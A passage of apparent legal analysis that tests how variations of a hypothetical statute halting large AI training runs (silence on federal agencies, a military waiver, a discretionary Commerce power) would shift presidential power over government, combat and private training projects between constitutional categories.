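| Government project in wartime, update to a model in combat | Three | The update is part of conducting a campaign | Money and general rules, but perhaps not decisions made during a campaign | The same few plaintiffs | President wins; slightly better than even |

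### Changing one fact at a time

The first version of the Act says only that "no person" may train above the limit and does not mention federal agencies. Nothing changes for the private laboratory. A government project, however, might escape the Act, because the Court presumed in *Return Mail* that "person" does not include the government. The project would then move to category two, or to category one if Congress had given the department money or authority broad enough to cover it. Supporters of the halt could cite *Nardone* in reply, but they could not be sure that a court would accept the argument.

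Silence would also make a takeover more attractive. A President could buy the laboratory's computers, hire its engineers as federal employees and continue the run as a government project. A forced seizure would remain in category three even if the training did not, because Congress would have declined to authorize the seizure. Contracting with the laboratory to continue the run would not work either, because the statute would cover a contractor as a "person".

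Another version restores the original wording and adds a waiver. The President may permit a military training run for 90 days after certifying that the forces need it for a current operation and that no permitted model would do. A President who makes that finding honestly is in category one. The waiver would matter most for the combat update, where the President's constitutional case is strongest, because the President could rely on the statute instead. It would also weaken the legal position of a President who ordered a run without certifying, as in *Hamdan*.

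The waiver would do little for a private laboratory in peacetime because the laboratory would have no current operation to support. A looser waiver, worded like the provision in *Trump v. Hawaii*, could move almost any training run in the table to category one.

Finally, the statute could replace the prohibition with a discretionary power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but let the Secretary of Commerce use it against agencies as well as companies. Until the Secretary ordered a stop, every version except a forced takeover would move to category one, or close to it, in peace or war.

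Once the Secretary issued an order, training that defied it would return to category three in every version of the halt, until that Secretary or a more willing successor withdrew the order.
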